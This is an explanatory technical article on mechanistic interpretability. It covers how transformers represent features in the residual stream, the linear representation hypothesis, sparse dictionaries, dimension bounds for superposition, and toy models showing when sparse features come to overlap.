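# Superposition and Sparse Feature Coding in Transformer Residual Streams

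## Transformers, residual streams and features

Superposition is a neural network's use of overlapping directions to represent more properties than its internal vectors have dimensions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and is one explanation for why a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, and in particular the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that Geoffrey Hinton was already discussing concepts spread over many units in 1986, and that the main tool for separating such concepts descends from research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

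### One token through a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in that vocabulary comes next. The example used here is the last token, "of", at position 5 in the text "Ottawa is the capital of", with one token per word.

The model first looks the token up in a table that holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. The token's vector, called its embedding, becomes the starting value of the residual stream at position 5, and it holds nothing about Ottawa yet. We write h_(ℓ,t) for the stream at position t after layer ℓ, so the starting value is h_(0,5). The stream's width d, the number of entries in the vector, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda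 and colleagues, 2021).

The layers come next, and each contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. To compute its output at position 5, the head takes the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of that position's query with the key at each position from 1 to 5. Softmax turns the five scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the five values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, expands the average back to d numbers. If most of the weight falls on position 1, information about Ottawa arrives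 at position 5. The weights, which determine where information comes from, can vary independently of the value and output matrices, which determine what information moves.

The MLP block processes each position separately. One matrix maps the d numbers to a longer list, typically of 4d numbers, whose entries are the block's neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to d numbers. The nonlinear step lets a neuron respond to a conjunction, such as "Ottawa" together with "capital of", which a purely linear map cannot do.

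Both blocks add their output to the stream:

m = h_(ℓ−1,t) + attention output at t

h_(ℓ,t) = m + MLP output computed from m

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so what one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights.

Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries and multiplies by a learned scale. After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax then converts logits z_i into probabilities:

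p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With only two tokens in the vocabulary and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

The contents of the residual stream change with depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a stream that encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and a readable prediction at the last, with the computation in between. By comparison, a transformer with no layers multiplies the embedding directly by W_U, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". After "of", these statistics favour "the" over "Canada".

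### Reading and writing along directions

Every block gets its input by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which takes the dot product of the stream with each row. A dot product with a vector of length 1 measures how far the stream extends in that vector's direction. Researchers call this "reading" a direction, and they call adding a multiple of the vector to the stream "writing" it.

Suppose d is 2, the stream is h = (3, 1), and a block reads along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reading is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If another block then writes 2 units along u, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the stream, which becomes (4.2, 2.6). The reading along u rises by the 2 units written, to 4.6. The write also changes the reading along every other direction that is not at right angles to u. For example, the reading along the first axis, (1, 0), rises from 3 to 4.2, while the reading along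 v = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u, stays at 1.8.

The choice of axes here was arbitrary. With u and v as the axes, the original stream has coordinates (2.6, 1.8), and its length and dot products are unchanged. Similarly, rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves the model's outputs the same if every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it gets the compensating rotation. Entry 117 of a residual stream therefore need not stand for anything. Inside an MLP block, however, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other possible axes. Interpretability researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis, which the residual stream lacks.

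The architecture implies that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that none of its axes should be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1280. They trained it with a normalisation that treats all directions alike, because the usual one depends slightly on the axes. Rotating the trained model at random hardly changed its loss. Yet in the unrotated stream a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, which should not occur if no axis is special. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter. A follow-up on a 12-million-parameter model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,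 found no privileged basis after training with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. Coordinates in a real model can therefore be unusual because of how it was trained, which may have nothing to do with meaning.

John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that all this adding and projecting does not make the network more or less linear. The stream at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier blocks have written. But if a vector v is added at layer q, the stream at a later layer does not simply shift by v, because every block after q computes a nonlinear function of its altered input and so writes a different output. Hewitt grants that adding vectors to the stream often has tidy effects in practice, but he objects when people cite the architecture as the reason to expect them, because the evidence has to come from experiments.

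### What counts as a feature

Researchers usually want to read "features" from the stream, but the word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made superposition a central topic of the field, considers several. One definition counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as well as "cat" and "car", and it looks like a mixture of features. Another counts only concepts that humans understand, which excludes too much, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure no chemist has named. The paper loosely settles on a third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it concedes that this is slightly circular.

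Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the definition makes sense only if the world comes divided into such properties and a big enough network would give each its own unit. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is one feature or a compound of breeds. The number of features in a model also depends partly on how a researcher counts them. A model that handles coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, may represent six features and combine them, but a researcher who looks for nine (red circle, red square and so on) will find nine.

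Other definitions start from the model's own computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. On this view, a feature may have no human name and may not even be a property of the input. Smith gives the example of a loop counter in a program, which has a definite job but whose meaning would be hard to work out from the program's inputs and outputs alone. In practice, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes, researchers use the word for whatever their method produces, such as a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit diagram, and the ambiguity reflects disagreement about the right level of analysis. A working definition that covers most of these uses is a property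 of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents.

### The linear representation hypothesis

How the model represents a feature is then a separate and empirical question. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions. If w_i is the direction of feature i, and x_i is how strongly that feature is present, then

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + …

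Only the step from feature strengths to vector has to be linear. The strengths can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways; whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, is hardly a linear function of its words. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, separated two ideas that the 2022 statement had treated as one. The first is that each feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He regards the second as the deeper property, and it allows features with more than one dimension.

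The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that features represented as directions are easy for the network to use. A neuron first computes a dot product, so it can detect such a feature in one step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take further layers to decode. Word embeddings offer a well-known empirical precedent, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

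The evidence collected in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) is patchy. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the problems on one test of word analogies but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Other evidence comes from a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first used linear probes, which are classifiers that only take dot products and add a constant, to recover from its residual stream whether a square held a black or a white piece. The probes were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which showed that the stream did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by color. In two language models, relations that are frequent in the training text, such as country and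 capital, were linear, while rare ones, such as company and chief executive, were not.

Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all features this way. He considers the weak version well supported but doubts the strong one, and later wrote that he should have called the essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". For example, a chess program may handle knight moves with a collection of small heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak version, since any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". The formal results do not help much here, because they concern only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

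They instead make the claim about one feature at a time. For a given model, location in it, feature and set of texts, the feature is linearly represented at that location if some matrix W and offset b exist such that W h + b estimates the feature with an average error, over those texts, below a stated tolerance. Showing that the model uses the feature also requires changing the representation and checking whether the output changes to match, because a probe can succeed on information that later layers ignore. Stated this way, the hypothesis is testable, and it is true for many combinations of model, layer, feature and data and false for others. Most methods for finding features assume it wholesale, which is risky.

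### Sparsity, bases and dictionaries

Another important assumption is that most properties of the data are absent most of the time. Few tokens in a large body of text refer to Martin Luther King, and few belong to a clause about music. Elhage and colleagues build this into the artificial data of *Toy Models of Superposition* by setting each feature to zero with probability S and otherwise drawing its strength uniformly between 0 and 1. With n features, an average of n(1 − S) are then active at once. If each of a hundred thousand features were active on one token in ten thousand, about ten would be active per token. This property, that only a few of all possible features are active together, is called sparsity. Every coordinate of the residual stream can still be nonzero, because a sum of ten arbitrary directions generally has a nonzero component along every axis.

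Sparsity matters because of a difference between a basis and a dictionary. A basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d vectors, and any vector is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way. In the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the stream h = (3, 1) has the coordinates 3 and 1, and no other pair will do. Now add u = (0.6, 0.8) from before as a third vector. The set is now an overcomplete dictionary, meaning that it has more entries than the space has dimensions, and uniqueness is gone. The stream is 3 of the first entry, 1 of the second and none of u. It is equally 2.4 of the first, 0.2 of the second and 1 of u. In fact, for any number c,

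(3, 1) = (3 − 0.6c) × (1, 0) + (1 − 0.8c) × (0, 1) + c × u

so there are infinitely many decompositions. The same holds for any set of candidate features larger than d, including the one in the 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues, which assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary.

Preferring sparse decompositions can single out one answer. The vector (1.2, 1.6) also has infinitely many decompositions in this dictionary, but only one uses a single entry, namely 2 of u. If the network produced the vector by writing one feature, this sparsest decomposition is the correct one. For (3, 1), sparsity does not identify a unique decomposition. No single entry produces it, and three pairs of entries do: 3 of the first axis and 1 of the second; 2.25 of the first axis and 1.25 of u; or −3 of the second axis and 5 of u. Forbidding negative amounts rules out the last pair but leaves the other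 two.

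## Superposition and how many features fit

A researcher can write down an overcomplete dictionary for any set of vectors. Superposition is a stronger claim, about what the network itself represents.

### A definition with two conditions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues define superposition simply as having more features than dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if n features have a direction each and n exceeds d, some of the directions must overlap. Overlap on its own is no achievement, since anyone can draw a thousand arrows in a plane. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, therefore adopt a definition that also demands recovery. A set of features is in superposition if

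1. each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. one fixed decoder, meaning a function from the vector h back to the feature strengths, recovers every strength with a mean squared error of at most ε times that strength's variance.

Two overlapping features in a plane could meet both conditions, so showing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions also requires counting the recoverable features.

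The smallest example of superposition in a plane has three features, with directions of length 1 at 120° to each other. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then h equals its direction, and the dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The other two features have strength 0, so their values of −0.5 are false signals, called interference. When only one feature is active, a decoder that replaces negative dot products with zero gets all three strengths right. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions sum to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this from the case where no features are active. Whether three features fit into two dimensions therefore depends on which combinations occur and on how the decoder works.

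### Three things that resemble superposition

Superposition is often confused with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are common. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Superposition would explain this, because with more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one along u = (0.6, 0.8) and the other along v = (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds with 0.6 to one feature and 0.8 to the other, so it is polysemantic. Yet u and v are at right angles, so a dot product reads each feature exactly. Rotating the axes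 changes the neurons' responses but not the dot products between feature directions.

Neurons may also mix quantities because the task requires it. A network can compute the product xy from the squares of x + y and x − y, and its neurons will then respond to both x and y even though there are only two quantities to represent. The architecture favours no axes in the residual stream, so we would expect its coordinates to mix several features with or without superposition.

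Low-rank compression also stores many numbers in few, but it relies on redundancy. If every input has three feature strengths and the third always equals the sum of the other two, the data lie in a plane, and two numbers reconstruct all three exactly, even if no strength is ever zero. If the three strengths are instead independent, equally variable and always present, any linear reconstruction from two dimensions has a total squared error of at least one feature's variance. For n features in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues put the minimum at n − d variances. Storing two features and dropping the third reaches this minimum. The 120° arrangement reaches it too if the decoder scales each reading by two thirds, but it spreads the error over all three features. By this measure, a linear decoder gains nothing from overlap. Accordingly, when Elhage and colleagues trained a purely linear model,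 it always kept the most important features, as many as it had dimensions, and dropped the rest.

A network can also represent more things than it has dimensions by building them from shared parts. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, six neurons, three for colour and three for shape, can represent all nine objects. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this composition and contrasts it with a dense code that assigns each object an arbitrary pattern. The dense code needs only four on-off neurons, which have 16 possible patterns. In the compositional code, the vectors for red circle and red square, scaled to length 1, have a dot product of 0.5. The six underlying directions are still orthogonal, and the overlap correctly reflects the shared colour. In the dense code, the patterns for red circle and red square need not have anything in common, and a dot product generally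 cannot pick out "red".

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. If n on-off features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations to tell apart. Since d on-off neurons have only 2ᵈ states, n cannot exceed d. If exactly one feature is active at a time, the same neurons can represent 2ᵈ features. Sparse features lie between these extremes. A million features with exactly 50 active can form about 2⁷⁸² different active sets, compared with 2^1,000,000 if any number could be active.

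### How much random directions overlap

Far more than d directions fit into d dimensions if each pair may overlap slightly, and choosing them at random works well. For two random vectors of length 1 in d = 4,096 dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the dot product is therefore 1/√d = 1/64, or about 0.016.

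A million such vectors form about 500 billion pairs, and the worst pair overlaps by much more than the typical one. The chance that a given pair has a dot product larger than μ in size is at most about 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Multiplying by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives an expected number of such pairs of at most about n² exp(−dμ²/2). This falls to 1 at

μ = √(4 ln n / d)

which for a million vectors is about 0.12. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this argument for random vectors whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d.

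Solving for n gives about exp(dμ²/4) random directions whose overlaps stay below a chosen μ. This number grows exponentially with d, but it also depends heavily on μ. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2 and about 28,000 for μ = 0.1. For μ = 0.05 it is only 13, far fewer than the 4,096 directions that could be exactly orthogonal.

Arranging the vectors carefully could lower the largest overlap, but not below the Welch bound, √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is about 0.016 for a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The minimum total that Shi and colleagues give implies that such an arrangement could lower the mean squared overlap by at most 0.4% compared with random vectors.

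### How interference adds up

Small overlaps matter because several features are active together. If h is the sum of the active directions w_j times their strengths x_j, the reading of feature i is

w_i · h = x_i + Σ x_j (w_i · w_j), summed over the other active features j

The sum is the interference. With random directions and strengths of 1, each term typically has a size of about 0.016 and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms partly cancel. The typical size of the sum therefore grows with the square root of the number of terms, and is √(k/d) for k active features. It is about 0.11 with 50 active features and about 0.31 with 400.

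Suppose a later neuron counts a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5, and the interference is roughly normally distributed, as it is for random directions. With 50 active features, about 3 of the million absent ones exceed the threshold, along with practically all of the 50 present ones. With 400 active features, about 55,000 absent ones exceed it, so the neuron can't distinguish the 400 present ones from them. The total number of features matters far less than the number active at once. Doubling the dictionary to two million features would only raise the false alarms in the first case from about 3 to about 6.

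### Recovering the features with an elaborate decoder

Reading each feature with a single dot product uses only part of the information in h. A more elaborate decoder could search for a sparse set of strengths that accounts for the whole vector. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies when such a search succeeds. Its standard decoder, basis pursuit, picks the set of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce h exactly.

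With the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), basis pursuit represents h = (1.2, 1.6) as 2u, because that coefficient of 2 is smaller than the sum of 2.8 needed with the two axes. It represents h = (3, 1) as 2.25 of the first axis plus 1.25 of u, with a sum of 3.5. That answer is wrong if the network wrote 3 of the first axis and 1 of the second, which have a sum of 4. Two dimensions are too few to guarantee the recovery of two active features out of three.

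Classical results from around 2006 show that when d is of order k log(n/k), there are dictionaries, including suitable random ones, for which basis pursuit recovers every set of up to k strengths exactly. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) present a 2010 proof that any decoder that must also approximate vectors that are not exactly sparse needs at least this order of dimensions, even with unlimited computing power.

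"Of order" omits a constant factor that matters at realistic sizes. For a million features with 50 active, k ln(n/k) is about 500. *Bounds of restricted isometry constants in extreme asymptotics* (2012) gives d ≥ 37 k ln(n/d) as a sufficient condition for basis pursuit to succeed on random dictionaries with normally distributed entries. In this example, that requires about 8,800 dimensions. At d = 4,096, the condition is met only up to about 20 active features. It holds strictly in the limit where n is much larger than d, and because it is sufficient rather than necessary, recovery may well succeed with fewer dimensions.

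Nearly orthogonal pairs do not guarantee recovery, because recovery also depends on how the directions sum. The three directions at 120° are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they sum to zero.

### Reading each feature with one dot product

A neuron in the next layer reads the stream through a single dot product, not by running basis pursuit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng therefore ask how many dimensions are needed for every feature to be readable this way. The network writes each feature i along a direction a_i, and a later layer reads it with a probe b_i. For every input with at most k nonzero strengths, all between −1 and 1, the reading b_i · h must be within ε of the true strength of every feature i.

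Their upper bound uses random directions, with a_i and b_i equal. If no pair overlaps by more than μ, then k active features cause an error of at most kμ, when all the overlaps happen to push the same way. Keeping this below ε requires μ to be no more than ε/k. Since the largest overlap shrinks only as 1/√d, an overlap k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. Setting √(4 ln n / d) equal to ε/k gives

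d = 4k² ln n / ε²

For a fixed error ε, Garg and colleagues state this as order k² log n. With n = 1,000,000 features, k = 50 of them active, and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 550,000 dimensions, more than half the number of features. At d = 4,096, it guarantees that error for at most four active features.

The earlier calculation found 50 active features easy to read at d = 4,096 because it assumed a typical set, for which positive and negative errors largely cancel. In the worst case, the errors add up. Among a million random directions, the 50 with the largest positive overlaps with a given feature overlap it by about 0.064 on average. If exactly those 50 are active, the interference is about 3.2, more than three times the reading an active feature would give. Covering only typical sets takes about 2k ln n / ε² dimensions by the same kind of estimate, or around 5,500 to keep all but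 one or two of the million readings within 0.5 of their correct values. Covering every possible set multiplies the number of dimensions by an extra factor of k.

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions can need far fewer dimensions than random ones. For any choice of a_i and b_i, d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). Their proof starts with an n-by-n table of the dot products b_i · a_j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature, and the other entries are interference. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. A 2003 theorem by Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies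 that there are many such pairs and that at least one feature has 2k or more others interfering with it this strongly. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and when k that do so are active together, the error exceeds ε.

The proof has to allow a_i and b_i to differ, because separate probes can remove interference from overlapping directions. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) gives the reverse. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of features that remain readable although their written directions are all almost parallel. Such constructions need vectors longer than 1, which would amplify any noise in the stream. If all the vectors have length 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must point almost along its own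 feature's direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

The lower bound applies only if ε is larger than √5 × k^(3/2)/√n. For a million features with 50 active, ε must exceed 0.79, an error too large to tell a present feature from an absent one. The paper treats this restriction as minor because it mainly considers k of the order of log n, which is about 14 here. Another theorem covers the practical case, where features are either on or off and each reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The lower bound then has the same order for any k below √n. Adding an offset to the dot product and applying an increasing activation function, as a neuron does, therefore does not change the order either. Neither theorem gives a numerical constant, so they cannot be used to determine whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for a particular n and k.

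### Why the bounds do not count a model's features

An upper bound on the dimensions needed shows that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training finds it or that the model has any use for so many features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a model with 10,000 dimensions in a world of 10 million features might represent only ten of them, in which case there is no superposition.

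Lower bounds can also be misleading because they assume that errors must be small for every combination of k features. Many combinations never occur in text, and features that are never active together can be represented by opposite directions without interfering. A model may also decode rare combinations incorrectly if those errors add little to its training loss. However, features that often occur together can interfere more than the calculation for random sets suggests.

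The calculation also needs a value for k, which nobody knows for a real model and which depends on whether, for example, a red circle counts as one feature or two. The estimate of n varies so much with k that it is of little use as a count. With random directions, d = 4,096 and a permitted error of 0.5, the worst-case formula gives about 9 million features for k = 4, 28,000 for k = 5 and 55 for k = 8.

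Both kinds of bound treat the stream as an exact sum of features along single directions, but real activations may also contain noise and features that do not fit this format. Limited numerical precision is probably a less serious problem. If each of 4,096 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector can carry 32,768 bits, while specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 782 bits, plus a few hundred for their strengths. The difficulty lies in reading the features rather than storing them. An MLP block with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions also takes only 16,384 dot products, so the next block does not necessarily read all million features, even if any one of them could be read.

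To count the features in an actual model, researchers have to infer them from its activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which this is possible in principle: a well-behaved dictionary, at most K active features per input, and inputs varied enough to cover every combination of features. Any competing dictionary that offers the best available trade-off between its size and the number of features it uses per input is then either the same dictionary or needs at least 2K features for some input. Under these conditions the activations determine the number of features, but ordinary text probably does not cover every combination.

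## Why sparse features come to overlap

Even if a network has room for overlapping directions, training need not produce them, because every overlap causes errors. Elhage and colleagues studied when training does produce overlap, using a network small enough to analyse by hand, and found that it depends on sparsity. Leaving a feature out causes an error every time the feature is active, while an overlap can be arranged to cause errors only when two features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

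### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n independent feature strengths with the sparsity S described earlier: a feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and its strength is then uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and n columns, where d is smaller than n, compresses the list into a vector h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction w_i of feature i. The network reads each feature back along the direction it was written in, adds a bias b_i, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

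x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

For a single feature, this is

x′_i = ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i), summed over the other features j

where the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average over inputs of

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i is a weight fixed in advance, which stands in for how much a real task would depend on feature i.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the trained network gave the five most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the network began to represent less important features as well, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. At high sparsity even the most important features shared their dimensions.

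### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has n = 2 and d = 1, so W consists of two numbers and h is a single number. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1. We leave out the biases for now.

One option is to store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0). The first reading is then always right and the second is always 0, so the error is x_2 itself. The second feature is active with probability p, and the average square of a uniform strength is 1/3. The loss is therefore

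Ip/3

The other option is to store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the two readings are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only the first feature is active, its reading is correct, and ReLU turns the other reading, −x_1, into the correct value of 0. The same holds if only the second is active. Errors occur only when both are. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. The error is always the smaller of the two strengths, whose average square is ∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 1/6 for two uniform strengths. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is

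(1 + I)p²/6

This is less than Ip/3 whenever

p < 2I/(1 + I)

Suppose p = 0.1. If the features are equally important, storing only the first loses 0.033 and storing both loses 0.0033, a tenth as much. If the second feature's importance is I = 0.1, the losses are 0.0033 and 0.0018, so storing both is still better, but by less than a factor of two. At that importance, storing only the first would be better once p exceeded 0.18. At p = 0.1, the second feature isn't worth storing if its importance is below about 0.053.

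With a bias, the network can set a dropped feature's reading to its average, p/2, instead of 0, which lowers the loss from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). If the opposite pair is unchanged, the threshold for overlap falls to 4I/(2 + 5I). For I = 1 it falls from 1 to 0.57, and for I = 0.1 from 0.18 to 0.16. Biases can also improve the opposite pair, but at p = 0.1 they reduce its loss by less than 1%.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every W in the case without biases and found a third arrangement, with both weights near 1/√2. Each reading is then the average of the two strengths. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposite pair's loss when p exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). So two important features that are active most of the time end up merged, even though they are independent.

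### Why a linear model gains nothing from sparsity

Without ReLU, the opposite pair gives the readings x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1. If only the first feature is active, the second reading is −x_1, which ReLU would have set to zero. The loss becomes (1 + I)p/3. However rare the features are, this is p/3 more than the loss from dropping the second feature, which is Ip/3.

This is true of larger linear models too. If the biases remove any average error, a linear model's loss depends on the inputs only through the variances and covariances of the features. Independent features with the same sparsity all have variance p/3 − p²/4 and no covariance, so the loss for every W is proportional to this variance. Changing p multiplies all the losses by the same amount and does not change which W is best.

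A linear decoder also does badly on an opposite pair that already exists. Shi and colleagues calculate this for two features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The best linear decoder captures half of each feature's variance at any p, whereas the ReLU decoder captures 1 − p/(1 − p), or 89% at p = 0.1. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

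### A sharp change between strategies

To test the two-feature calculation, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with the second feature's importance ranging from 0.1 to 10 and p ranging from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. The networks either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or, when it was important enough, stored it alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp and resembled the calculated ones.

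"Toy Models of Superposition" describes this abrupt change in the best weights as a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. In the paper's calculation, the lowest attainable loss is continuous at a boundary, but its slope jumps because a different W becomes the best. At p = 0.1, the second feature's best weight changes from 0 to −1 when its importance rises past 0.053.

That calculation compares only a few fixed values of W, which makes the changes look sharper than they are. McGrath's exact solution shows that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, which he uses to explain a blurred region in the trained results. The switch between opposite and merged weights, however, does appear to be abrupt. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions, so the exact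 boundaries are a poor guide to other networks.

Sparsity may also be a proxy for a more general property, kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean divided by the squared variance. Shi and colleagues describe a variant of the toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), with a quadratic objective, in which features of intermediate importance can share dimensions when their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. When it is below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. An on-off feature that is active 10% of the time has a kurtosis of about 8.

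### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the loss can be split according to how many are active at once. When p is small enough, inputs with a single active feature contribute most of the loss. If only feature j is active, feature i gets a false reading of (w_i · w_j) x_j, which ReLU removes if the dot product is negative. These inputs therefore add interference loss only when two features' directions are less than 90° apart. Finding the best arrangement of directions resembles the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere.

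Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Dividing 30 by the number of features represented gives the average number of dimensions per feature, which stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. To see what share each feature had, they defined its dimensionality as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has D_i = 1. In the earlier example of three directions at 120°, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, so each feature has 2/3 of a dimension. Across the trained networks, the values clustered at a few such fractions:

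| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Dot products between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | several values |

A network with 30 dimensions contains many of these small arrangements, each in a subspace orthogonal to the others. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up in one reading.

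The pentagon's neighbouring directions have a positive dot product, which ReLU does not remove but a negative bias can. In a replication by Neubauer and Assis, the best arrangement of six sparse on-off features in two dimensions was a hexagon with directions of length √2 and biases of −1. When one feature is on, its own dot product is 2, its two neighbours' are 1, and the rest are negative. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU gives exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. This relies on every active feature having strength 1. A feature with strength 0.5 would have a dot product of 1, and the bias would reduce it to 0. When strengths vary, a negative bias removes false signals but also weakens true ones.

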